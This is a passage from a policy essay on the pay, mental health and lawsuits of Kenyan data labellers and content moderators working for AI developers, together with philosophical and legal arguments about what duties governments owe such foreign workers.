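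Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over the moderation work, deny the moderators' claims and say that workplace professionals looked after their mental health. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can employ counsellors and still set targets that leave workers no time to see them. The four labellers on the OpenAI project described this situation.

Comparing moderators across countries could help separate the effects of the material from those of working conditions. The Global Center on AI Governance, an African research organisation, says that the Data Workers' Inquiry found more distress and lower wellbeing among African moderators than among moderators elsewhere. Since moderators everywhere see disturbing material, pay, insecurity or poor support may add to the harm. African moderators may also see worse material, for example because they read the language of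 a country at war.

Researchers have begun to follow moderators over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, published in December 2025, tracked the self-reported wellbeing of people in a tailored psychological programme over 18 months. Studies like this can help employers decide what support to offer. They provide less evidence about moderators who have no such programme, and the Kenyan workers complain that they lack one.

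Some AI testers face material similar to what content moderators see. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares moderators with red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful content and record the results. Red-teamers have to invent the requests as well as read the answers. Safety institutes employ red-teamers, so they have a reason to study the health effects, at least on their own staff.

### The Kenyan court cases

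Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content at Sama's office in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate psychological support and action against a union. Nothias follows his case and two others in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, a legal overview from March 2026.

The second case began in March 2023, after Sama had announced that it would close its moderation centre. The moderators said that Sama was dismissing them to punish them for organising, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. Meta and Sama described the dismissals as redundancies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. The case started with 43 moderators and had 187 by 2026.

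Meta argued in both cases that a Kenyan court could not judge a company registered in the United States and Ireland, and that it did not employ the moderators. The labour court disagreed, and one judge called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators used Facebook's own software to review content. In June 2023 the court issued interim orders that included medical and psychological care for the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeal, so both cases could go to trial.

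These rulings matter to workers in other supply chains because they suggest that a client can be answerable because of its control over the work, even if another company's name is on the contract. But they came at an early stage and settled only whether Meta has to answer the allegations in Kenya. No judge has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The parties tried mediation in August 2023, but the broadcaster VOA reported that the talks collapsed in October. Meta had earlier said it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, and Sama said it had always followed Kenyan law. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of using the talks to buy time.

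The two cases are now joined. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination on her sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. The court also called witnesses for Sama and from the government's workplace safety authorities, and refused Sama's request to throw out Motaung's amended claim. The moderators were still waiting for a hearing date almost four years after Motaung sued. In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

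Pay is also part of the dispute. The moderators say they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. Some told the Associated Press they made 60,000 shillings ($414) a month for eight-hour days, as Newsday reported. That is nearly three times the basic salary of the junior labellers on the OpenAI project, so pay varied even within Sama. The gap with Europe and the United States does not prove exploitation, because rents and wages are generally much lower in Nairobi. The health insurance may be a stronger point for the moderators. They say it covered about 50,000 shillings, less than a month's pay, in a job they describe as inherently dangerous.

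In August 2026 another 30 former Sama workers sued Meta and Sama. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes their work as closer to AI training than to content moderation. They labelled, transcribed and assessed images and sound, some of it from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. One worker, whom the court papers call MAE, says that everything he saw on his screen on his first day was sexual, that his job description had not mentioned this, and that when he protested he was given a confidentiality agreement to sign.

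The workers want the court to declare that agreement void. They also filed an exit form that forbids former employees from talking about the company for five years, and a work schedule that would lengthen the working day from seven hours to almost eight and a half and cut the break from 46 minutes to 30. They are asking for 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, although those figures imply 36 claimants rather than 30. These are allegations in a new case, and a court will be able to check the documents more easily than claims about what appeared on someone's screen.

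The third case in Nothias's overview concerns harm from the use of AI. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group say that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. One claimant's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home after people attacked him in Facebook posts. Kenya's High Court accepted the case because moderators were reviewing Facebook content in Nairobi when it was filed (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The moderators' location thus allowed victims in another country to sue in Kenya. The judges were due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026.

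Gathimba also argues that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama raised its lawsuits with Kenya's president. This makes Kenya less likely to use its seat in the Network to raise the treatment of data workers.

### Lost contracts and new unions

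In April 2026 Meta ended a large data-labelling contract with Sama, and Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi. Most of those workers had been on Meta projects, as Caleb Sama (2026) reports in *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends*. Some of the work was for Meta's smart glasses. An investigation by two Swedish newspapers and Kenyan journalists found that contract workers in Nairobi routinely reviewed and labelled what the glasses had recorded (cited in TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*).

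Workers had told those journalists that they saw people in private and embarrassing situations. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story came out, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing suggests but does not prove that the story caused the cancellation.

Four Sama employees said that managers had blamed the end of the OpenAI work in 2022 on an earlier Time investigation of Facebook moderation, although Sama's official reason was the request for illegal images. Data workers can reasonably fear that they will lose their jobs because of bad publicity before it improves their conditions, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. An outside investigator could also do harm by exposing a contractor without a plan for its workers.

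Automation threatens the simpler jobs because AI models can now grade other models' answers, although people still had to check the AI judge in the institutes' multilingual exercise. Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and assess answers that a general labeller could not judge. These experts usually have other work available, so they can bargain for better terms than a labeller in Nairobi whose alternative is a receptionist's wage.

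UNI Global Union doubts that machines will soon replace moderators. It says people still train the AI systems, review their mistakes and identify the most disturbing content, often while software monitors their speed. If a filter removes the easy cases, the remaining ones may well be worse. Fewer people would then do the work, but each might need more protection.

In May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. In an interview published by Eco-Business (*Q&A*), UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, says people who label data and moderate content are "being paid very little" and wants technology companies to make it easier for workers to bargain collectively. But a union at a single contractor has limited power because the client can move the contract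 elsewhere, as the layoffs at Sama showed.

At a workshop in Nairobi in April 2026, Kenya's Data Labelers Association took its case to people who work on AI safety and helped to present new findings on data workers' conditions. The Global Center on AI Governance organised the workshop with Careful Industries, a British research firm. Participants discussed whether an AI system is safely made as well as safe to deploy, use and maintain. That definition of safety covers harm to workers, such as labellers' nightmares, as well as harm to users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

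## Do states owe anything to foreign workers who help make AI?

States have at least a duty not to harm foreign workers. Even philosophers who think governments should put their own citizens first accept this, though philosophers disagree about whether states owe foreigners much more. A government's duty is therefore clearer when it contributes to bad working conditions abroad, for example by paying for AI made under them, than when it only fails to prevent them.

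The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the modern debate largely to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls thought a just society would allow economic inequalities only if they benefited its worst-off members. He meant this principle for a single society, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether anything similar holds between people in different countries.

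### The case for putting citizens first

In *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish translation of his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice", Nagel (2015) argues that citizens can demand a justification for any arbitrary inequality their state's laws create, because the state makes those laws in their name and forces them to obey, with no way to opt out. A country's decision to turn away a migrant may change her life, but nobody expects her to accept the policy as her own. Nagel concludes that people owe one another equal opportunity and a fair distribution of wealth only if they live under a common sovereign, meaning a government with final authority to make and enforce the law.

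In his view, trade does not change this, because the institutions that regulate the world economy have no such authority over the people they affect. A labeller in Nairobi who prepares data for an American company would have no claim on the United States to American wages or opportunities.

In Nagel's view, foreigners still have several protections. Everyone has rights against violence, slavery and coercion, and a duty to rescue people in extreme need if they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own aims. A state can expect others to leave it alone only if it does not harm outsiders. If a society has inflicted damage that calls for compensation, all its members must contribute, including those who had no part in it. A contractor that took data workers' passports to force them to stay in their jobs would violate these basic rights. Paying them two dollars an hour probably would not,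 as long as they could live on it.

He finds it hard to choose between this view and a more global one. He admits that his own view is convenient for people in rich countries, but he thinks it is probably correct.

One reply to Nagel, *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (2016), traces his limit to the idea that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. That idea could help data workers more than Nagel intended, since a government is responsible for the contracts it signs as well as the laws it passes. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel make a different objection in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (Latin for "No justice outside the state?"). They think international cooperation can create duties that go beyond emergency aid but fall short of the equality that citizens owe each other. Fair treatment at work could be one of these duties.

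In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller defends the priority of citizens by arguing that members of a nation share an identity and make decisions together, so they should live with many of the consequences. If one country invests in its schools and another does not, the first may end up richer, and a rule of global equality would remove that difference. Miller also rejects the argument that nationality cannot matter because nobody chooses it. He replies that nobody chooses to be ill either, yet doctors rightly treat the sick differently from the healthy.

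But Miller wants everyone to have a minimum of basic human rights, and he asks who should act when people fall below it. Several kinds of connection can make a party responsible, including that it caused the harm, benefited from it, can put it right, or belongs to the same community as the victims. Kenya is connected to Kenyan data workers by community. A rich country that uses the AI they helped make is connected to them because it benefits and is able to help, and perhaps also because it helped cause the harm.

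### Why would duties to citizens be special?

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Robert Goodin (1988) explains the priority of citizens in a way that also limits it. He begins with cases in which a government must treat foreigners better than its own people. It may conscript citizens who live abroad, but not foreigners, even those who live in the country. It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property, but not property across the border. American law at the time capped a nuclear reactor operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada, that cap would not have applied to the Canadian victims under international law.

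These examples suggest that shared citizenship does not strengthen every duty. Citizens have a stronger claim to help than foreigners do, but often a weaker claim not to be harmed. One explanation is that a country works like a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Goodin rejects this explanation because it gets the membership wrong. The club would include foreign residents who work and pay taxes for decades, but exclude people born with disabilities so severe that they can never contribute.

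He prefers to think of special duties as general duties assigned to particular people. If a hundred people rush in to save a drowning swimmer, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with a doctor of their own than with a small share of every doctor's time. In the same way, everyone has duties to everyone else, and national borders assign each person to a government that can carry out those duties.

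Making each state responsible for its own citizens justifies favouring them only if everybody has a competent protector. When a government cannot or will not protect its people, other governments share a back-up responsibility for them, just as all the doctors in a hospital become responsible for a patient whom a clerk has left off every doctor's list. Goodin thought that people and resources were divided so badly among states that it was often wrong to put compatriots first.

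It is doubtful that Kenya's data workers have lost their state's protection. Their government wants to keep outsourced work, but the country's courts have let content moderators' claims against Meta proceed. Goodin would leave an appointed lifeguard to do the job unless the lifeguard were clearly and grossly incompetent, and Kenya's courts, though slow, have not yet failed that badly. His argument therefore gives other governments more reason to support Kenya's labour inspectors than to bypass them.

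### Three arguments for wider duties

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) argues that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer sees no reason why this duty should weaken when the child is far away. Critics object that the principle is too demanding and gives too little weight to special relationships.

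Singer's argument has another drawback for data workers. It implies that help should go where it does the most good, and a labeller with a monthly salary may be better off than a neighbour without work. A government that followed Singer strictly might spend its money on malaria nets and do nothing about data work.

Charles Beitz accepted Rawls's principle but not its restriction to one country. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he argued that trade and investment had tied countries into a single system of cooperation, which produces benefits and burdens for people everywhere. If so, the principle should apply to the worst-off people in the world. AI fits his description well, since a developer, a contractor and a labeller may work on the same product from two or three continents. Nagel, who thinks that political institutions create duties of justice, would reply that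 these people still have no common government. Beitz thinks they already have such duties because they cooperate.

Thomas Pogge tried to avoid that disagreement. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argued that rich states harm the poor, as well as failing to help them, by imposing international rules that keep people in poverty. For instance, these rules let whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources and borrow in its name. A dictator can thus finance his rule with loans that later generations must repay, while foreign companies and banks get legally valid deals. Rajczi explains in *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* that this argument is important because someone who believes in almost no duty to aid foreigners still believes in a duty not to harm them, and might therefore owe the global poor a great deal.

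Whether the global order harms the poor depends on what their situation is compared with. Pogge compares the present rules with others that governments could have adopted, under which far fewer people would lack basic necessities. The case for harm looks weaker if the comparison is with the past. Mathias Risse argued in *How Does the Global Order Harm the Poor?* (2005) that living standards had improved enormously under the global order. Similarly, a data worker could be better off than her parents were but worse off than she would be under fairer rules.

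Pogge's argument applies to AI most directly when a powerful state stops a weaker one from protecting its workers. The American AI centre has been told to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation, which could lead to this, although nobody has shown that the centre ever opposed a labour law. If it opposed one and the other country gave way, the United States would have helped to impose the working conditions that followed.

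### When does a government contribute to the harm?

Most governments deal with AI in less dramatic ways, and their contribution to harm is a matter of degree.

Suppose a health ministry wants software to read chest X-rays and hires a contractor abroad to label 100,000 images. It pays so little that the contractor can do the job only by paying workers less than the local minimum wage. The ministry has helped to cause the underpayment, and it could have calculated this beforehand. Nagel, Miller and Goodin could all object to that and still hold that citizens take priority.

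The ministry's role is smaller if it buys a finished chatbot from a large developer. The labelling is over by then, and the ministry's money may be a tiny part of the developer's income. But its payment helps to fund the next model, and if it knows that the developer's contractors mistreat people, it is paying for more mistreatment. A state that doesn't buy the chatbot but lets its residents use it contributes even less to the harm. It has failed to regulate an import, which on Nagel's view is wrong only if the abuse is serious enough to violate basic rights.

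A developer's customers together pay for the whole system, even though the developer would often have hired the same contractor without any one customer's purchase. A government could use that point to deny responsibility, but so could every other customer. It is hard to assign responsibility in such cases by considering each buyer separately, and Iris Marion Young developed her theory partly to deal with them.

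### Young's social connection model

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, takes her main example from the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, the contractor used several factories, and those factories gave some of the sewing to people working at home. Wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price. The factory owners could say, sometimes truthfully, that they were close to bankruptcy and that a rival would undercut them if they paid more.

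Courts and moral critics usually look for the person whose voluntary act caused a harm. Young calls this the liability model and wants to keep it for managers who break labour law or hire thugs to beat up union members. But punishing them does not reduce the pressure on prices, and for each factory that closes, she expects two more to open elsewhere. She calls the result structural injustice, in which many people follow accepted rules in pursuit of their own goals and together leave large groups exposed to domination or deprivation.

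On Young's social connection model, everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, so a person can have it without being guilty of anything. It also requires joint action, because one shopper boycotting a brand can't change the process alone. Young includes the workers themselves, who know the conditions best and have the strongest interest in improving them, but they need support from outsiders where employers punish union members.

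The connection that creates responsibility in Young's model can be very weak. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (McKeown, 2016) discusses what Young meant by connection, since shoppers do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes and yet are supposed to share responsibility. If using a chatbot is enough, nearly every government is connected to data workers. Young therefore needs a way to tell strong responsibilities from weak ones. She left that question open in her 2005 essay, but in the longer version, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she proposed considering an agent's power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

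Power is the ability to influence the process. The health ministry that orders labelled X-rays has a lot of it, because it can write a minimum wage and a limit on working hours into the contract. It has much less when it buys a few thousand chatbot accounts from a company with a billion users. A government that funds AI research has the most power before it pays out the grant, while the applicant still has to agree to its terms. A government that only promotes its AI industry can influence working conditions through trade policy and speeches, which work slowly and may not work at all.

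Privilege means benefiting from the injustice. A government that buys or funds AI gets cheaper services or faster research when data work is cheap, and one that promotes the industry may collect more tax. Young thinks people who benefit can also afford to change. Most rich states can, since data workers' wages are likely to be a small part of what AI costs them.

Interest is the most awkward of Young's four tests for governments. Data workers want better conditions, but a government that promotes AI wants its companies to grow quickly and may see higher labelling costs as a threat. Buyers have a somewhat better reason to care, because tired or frightened labellers make mistakes, and mistakes in X-ray labels could harm patients. Young would not excuse a government for having the wrong interests. She uses this test mainly to find who will push for change, which here is likely to be the workers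 and their unions.

Collective ability is the capacity to act with others through existing groups. Governments have more of it than almost anyone. They can agree on common contract terms, and members of the Network already meet to agree on testing methods. A developer might ignore one country's request for better working conditions, but it would find it hard to lose ten public-sector customers at once.

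Taken together, the four tests suggest that governments have the strongest responsibility to foreign data workers when they commission or directly fund the work. A government that only promotes its AI companies has a weaker responsibility, and is less likely to act on it because it wants those companies to succeed.

### If everyone is responsible, who acts?

A finance minister could accept all of this and still do nothing. If a thousand agents share a responsibility, each can wait for the others to act, with little to fear because Young does not want to blame them. Martha Nussbaum made part of this objection in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She argued that people who have a responsibility to act and don't are, after a while, guilty of that failure, and that it is strange to say nobody may blame them for it.

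Nussbaum is right about this, and her correction improves Young's theory. A government that learns about an abuse today may be blameless for it, but it is no longer blameless once it has renewed the contract for five years without asking any questions.

Young's four tests only partly answer the rest of the objection. They can show that the buyer of X-ray labels should do more than the buyer of chatbot accounts, but not how much more, or which of two similar buyers should act first. In his beach example, Goodin argues that bathers who want to swim without having to watch for people in trouble have a duty to appoint a lifeguard. Applied to data work, this suggests that governments' first duty is to decide who will do what, which is specific enough that a minister could fail to do it. They might agree, for example, that whoever pays for labelling must check the wages, while the country where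 the work takes place inspects the offices.

### A worked example: two dollars an hour

All these arguments assume something is wrong with the work. Suppose a worker earns $2 an hour labelling data and her next best job would pay $1.20 (these numbers and the next are invented). Her work adds $12 an hour of value after subtracting costs other than her wage, such as offices and supervisors. She took the job freely and knew what it involved.

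The deal creates a gain of $10.80 an hour, the difference between $12 and $1.20. She gets $0.80 of it, or about 7%, and the contractor and the developer share the other $10. Any wage between $1.20 and $12 would leave both sides better off than no deal. The table compares her current wage with alternatives, including a living wage, assumed here to be $3.50.

| Arrangement | Worker's hourly pay | Her gain over the next best job | Left for the companies |
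|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on the work | $1.20 | $0 | $0 |
| Present wage | $2.00 | $0.80 | $10.00 |
| Living wage | $3.50 | $2.30 | $8.50 |
| Wage if employers competed | $5.00 | $3.80 | $7.00 |
| Equal split of the gain | $6.60 | $5.40 | $5.40 |

Alan Wertheimer, whose *Exploitation* (1996) shaped much of the later debate, thought that a deal that benefits both sides is still exploitative if the price is unfair. He proposed judging fairness by the price a competitive market would produce, which need not split the gains equally. Paying $2 is exploitative if several labelling firms competing for the same workers would pay $5, but not if so many people want the job that even competing firms would pay only $2, however large the companies' profit. To decide, an investigator would need to know about the local labour market, not just how the wage compares with the value of the final product.

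Wertheimer also distinguished whether a deal is wrong from whether anyone should stop it. A ban would cost the worker $0.80 an hour, so workers would have little reason to support one. They might have more reason to support a wage floor. Each worker will accept $2 if she expects the next applicant to take it, but if the law forbids all of them to work for less than $3.50, the firm may well pay that, since it would still have $8.50 left.

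Matt Zwolinski is more sceptical of any intervention. In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), he argues that a worker's choice of a job is strong evidence that she prefers it to her alternatives, and that outsiders who remove the option will probably make her worse off. He also relies on the non-worseness claim, which Wertheimer had discussed. On this view, a company that hires nobody in Nairobi does nothing wrong, so a company that offers a worker there a job cannot be acting worse if she agrees to it and it leaves her $0.80 an hour better off. Zwolinski would oppose both the ban and the floor, but he would still want the state to punish force and fraud.

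His argument depends on the worker knowing what she is agreeing to. In one of the Kenyan lawsuits, a man says he found out only on his first day that the job involved sexual images. If so, the fact that he took the job is poor evidence that he preferred it. The argument also depends on the job leaving the worker better off. Over 1,800 hours a year, the hypothetical worker earns $1,440 more than in her next best job. If the work gives her a lasting illness that costs her more than that, she has not gained, and the non-worseness claim does not apply.

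Jeremy Snyder rejects the claim even for deals that do benefit the worker. In *Needs Exploitation* (2008), he argues that everyone has a general duty to help people in need, but usually has some freedom to decide whom to help. When a company hires someone who depends on it for a living, that general duty becomes a duty to her in particular. The company should then give up as much of its gain as it reasonably can until she reaches a decent standard of living. With $10 left over, it can easily afford the extra $1.50. Snyder's argument supports a living wage but gives no reason for a ban.

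Joe Horton gives an example of the same pattern in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children, and a passer-by could save one or both of them, but would lose both arms either way. Most people think she may stay outside. But if she goes in, it would be wrong to save only one child, even though one rescue is better than none. Doing some good can therefore be wrong when doing nothing is permissible. The comparison with wages is imperfect, because saving the second child requires no further sacrifice from the rescuer, whereas a higher wage costs the company money. Still, the example shows that Zwolinski cannot treat the non-worseness claim as obvious.

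### Ban, wage floor or no action?

None of the three philosophers gives a government good reason to ban the work in the example. That leaves a wage floor or no action, and the choice depends heavily on how many jobs a floor would destroy. If a floor of $3.50 an hour applies to 100 workers, and 20 of them lose their jobs and return to earning $1.20, those 20 lose a combined $16 an hour while the other 80 gain $120. The workers as a group gain overall unless about 65 of the 100 jobs disappear. But the 20 who lose their jobs get none of the others' gain, and they may have needed the work most.

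Young accepts that higher wages for some workers can mean lost jobs for others. But when normal wages are too low to live on, she thinks that is a reason to question the market conditions rather than accept the wages. She also thinks the state is the right body to set a wage floor, because decent employers then don't have to worry that others will undercut them.

The state that pays for the data is better placed to set a minimum wage than the state where the labellers work. If Kenya alone required $3.50 and the work moved abroad, the minimum would in effect bar Kenyan workers from it. The state paying for the data can ask for the same minimum, adjusted for living costs, wherever the contractor does the work, so moving to another country would save the contractor much less. That state would still have to check that the contractor paid what it promised, and that a developer did not respond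 by replacing the labellers with software.

In this example, a government that buys labelled data should pay enough to cover a living wage and require its contractor to pass the money on to the workers. A government that only buys a chatbot has a weaker version of the same duty. It could ask the developer for wage records, and the less power it has over the developer, the more sense it makes to join other buyers in asking.

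### Which part of the state should act?

None of this shows that a safety institute should be the body that meets these obligations. Philosophers usually write about what "a state" owes, but a state acts through ministries, courts, inspectorates and agencies with different skills and powers. A purchasing office writes the contract for the X-ray labels, a labour inspector can check payslips, and an aid department may already have staff in Nairobi. An AI safety institute understands models and has access to the companies that build them, which may or may not help here.

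Goodin thinks responsibilities should go to agents who can carry them out effectively, with enough resources to do so. Anyone who wants to make a safety institute responsible for data workers' conditions therefore has to show that the state has a duty to these workers, and that the institute would carry it out better than the other bodies ministers could choose. The second point depends on budgets, legal powers and staff, which moral philosophers have said little about.

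The gap also affects people who want to keep the institute's mandate narrow. They may be right that labour conditions belong elsewhere, but a minister does not meet the state's duty by telling the institute to leave the subject alone. If no other part of the government takes it up, the data workers are like Goodin's patient, who is in the hospital but on no doctor's list.

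## What does the law already require of states and companies?

Kenya must protect data workers in Nairobi, because international law requires states to protect people on their territory from abuse by companies. Whether a rich state must also control what its companies do in Kenya is disputed. Companies' duties depend on their size, where they do business, and whether a law covers services as well as goods. Britain makes larger companies report on slavery in their supply chains, and from July 2029 the EU will make the very largest look for abuses and deal with them. The European and American bans on goods made with forced labour probably do not cover data labelling.

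### States' duties beyond their borders

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) in June 2011. They are not a treaty and expressly create no new legal obligations. Some restate duties that states already have under treaties, and the rest are recommendations.

Principle 2 asks states to make clear that they expect companies based in their territory to respect human rights in all their operations. According to the official commentary, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what those companies do abroad. Nor does it generally forbid this, as long as the state has a recognised basis for jurisdiction. On this view, Britain could make British AI developers check their foreign contractors but would not have to.

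Under the principles, a state should do more when it is involved in the business. If a government gives a company substantial support, such as export credit, it should require due diligence where appropriate, meaning that the company must look for, prevent and remedy abuses. Under Principle 6, states should also "promote respect for human rights" among the companies they buy from, and the commentary suggests using contract terms. A health ministry that ordered labelled X-rays could, for example, write a minimum wage into the contract, but it would be hard to show that leaving the wage out broke any rule.

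Principle 8 is relevant to safety institutes to the extent that they shape how companies behave. Under it, governments should ensure that such agencies know about the state's human rights obligations and observe them when carrying out their mandates. A security mandate therefore does not exempt an institute from those obligations, though the principle does not give it any new task.

Six years later, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 24* (2017) went much further. The committee's independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that includes rights to fair wages and safe working conditions. In a 2019 introduction to the comment, Van Ho calls it unusual because most of the committee's general comments deal with a single right, while this one collects the committee's views on business.

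In the committee's view, states that have joined the covenant must pass laws requiring companies to carry out due diligence, including on their suppliers and subcontractors abroad. A state breaks the covenant if its failure to take reasonable measures leads to a foreseeable abuse. A government would struggle to argue that abuses in data labelling are unforeseeable, because reports from Nairobi have described them for years.

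The committee is also stricter about public purchasing. It warns that a state may be responsible if a public contract omits clauses protecting the contractor's workers. It refers governments to a 1949 convention on such clauses, but Britain withdrew from it in 1982.

The committee bases these duties abroad partly on the covenant's wording, which sets no general territorial limit and mentions international cooperation. It thinks it would be contradictory to let a state stay passive while a company under its control harmed people elsewhere. It also relies on an old rule that a state must not let its territory be used to damage another state, and on the International Court of Justice's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory.

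The 2004 opinion supports the committee's position less than the committee suggests. The court applied the covenant to land that Israel occupied, and observed that the covenant's rights are essentially territorial. Britain has no such control over an office in Nairobi. The rule about cross-border damage comes from cases such as one in which fumes from a Canadian smelter harmed American farms. An AI developer affects foreign workers less directly, through a contract and another company's decisions. The argument about control is stronger, because Britain can regulate a British developer even if it cannot regulate the contractor.

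The covenant binds the states that have joined it, including Britain, Kenya and every EU member. The committee's general comments are influential interpretations of the covenant, but they are not binding themselves. The committee also says that states must not obstruct other states in meeting their obligations. The American AI centre could breach this duty if it opposed a Kenyan law on data work, but the covenant would not bind it, because the United States signed the covenant in 1977 and never ratified it. A Kenyan worker could not complain to the committee about Britain either, because Britain has not joined the protocol that allows individual complaints.

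The Maastricht Principles of 2011 have even less formal standing. Academics, research institutes and human rights organisations adopted them, but no governments did. The preamble, reprinted in the *Maastricht Principles commentary* (2012), presents them as drawn from international law and meant to clarify states' duties abroad. The UN committee cites them in a footnote as a restatement of current law that also contributes to its "progressive development". Because progressive development means changing the law rather than describing it, a lawyer who used one of these principles against a government would still have to find a treaty or an established custom to support it.

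### One contractor and three customers

Suppose a Kenyan contractor labels images for three AI developers. The British one has a turnover of £60 million. The French one has 2,000 employees and a turnover of €700 million, and does no business in Britain. The American one sells €4 billion of services a year in the EU and has a business in London. The contractor pays less than the Kenyan legal minimum and offers no counselling to workers who look at violent images. In a worse version, it also keeps migrant workers' passports to stop them from leaving.

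| Law | Developers covered | Does data labelling count? | Who enforces it? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Modern Slavery Act | British and American | Yes | Home Office, through the courts | 2015 |
| EU due diligence directive | American | Yes | National supervisory authorities | 26 July 2029 |
| EU forced labour regulation | Any that sell products in the EU | Probably not | National authorities and the European Commission | 14 December 2027 |
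| US import ban | Any that import goods into the US | Almost certainly not | US Customs and Border Protection | 1930 |

The passports matter because the three laws other than the due diligence directive cover only forced labour and similar abuses. A 1930 international convention defines forced labour as work that someone does involuntarily and under threat of a penalty. Low pay and distressing images do not meet that definition by themselves, so most of the documented problems in Nairobi fall outside those three laws, although one of the Kenyan lawsuits alleges human trafficking.

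### Britain's duty to publish a statement

The reporting duty in section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* applies to any company or partnership, wherever it was formed, that carries on at least part of a business in the United Kingdom, supplies goods or services, and has a turnover of at least £36 million a year. Reed Smith's *What reforms to the Modern Slavery Act mean for organisations* explains that the threshold applies to global turnover, so a large American developer with a small London business has to report.

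These companies must publish a statement every year on the steps they have taken to prevent slavery in their business and supply chains, but they do not have to take any. GoodCorporation's *UK Modern Slavery Act reporting set to become more demanding* points out that a company may lawfully state that it took no steps. The British developer could publish a statement that mentioned neither Kenya nor data labelling.

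If a company doesn't publish a modern slavery statement, the Home Office can ask a court to order it to comply. The Home Office has never done so, according to CMS's *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements*.

The government introduced a bill to strengthen the law on 30 June 2026. Companies would have to report on their risk assessments, policies, training and due diligence, and on how well these worked. DLA Piper's *UK modern slavery reporting* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The British developer could be fined up to £1 million, since 1% of its turnover would be only £600,000. A committee of MPs was due to report on the bill by 3 November, and Reed Smith expected enforcement to begin with the 2027 reporting year.

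Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses* (2026) notes that the bill would punish companies for poor reporting but would not require due diligence. A developer might comply by reporting that it had found confiscated passports and done nothing, though few companies would want to publish that. Two parliamentary committees had recommended compulsory due diligence and a ban on imports made with forced labour. The government broadly agreed with their reports in October 2025, according to Linklaters' *UK Government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties*, but left both measures out of the bill.

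Australia plans to go further by making it a crime for a large company to fail to prevent modern slavery in its supply chain, unless it took "reasonable steps". According to Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act*, this implies a duty of due diligence. The offence would also cover slavery at foreign suppliers, and Australia's AI safety institute could help enforce it by passing on evidence.

British public bodies have a stronger tool in the Procurement Act, which requires them to exclude suppliers from contracts over certain modern slavery offences, according to the government's *PPN 009 guidance on tackling modern slavery in government supply chains*. This exclusion would matter if a developer were guilty of such an offence, but paying a contractor too little is not one.

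### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations and those of their business partners, and to prevent or end it. The directive covers suppliers' work on a company's services as well as its goods, so it includes labelling images for a chatbot. The rights in its annex include fair wages and safe working conditions. Underpaying the labellers could therefore count as an abuse even if they were free to leave.

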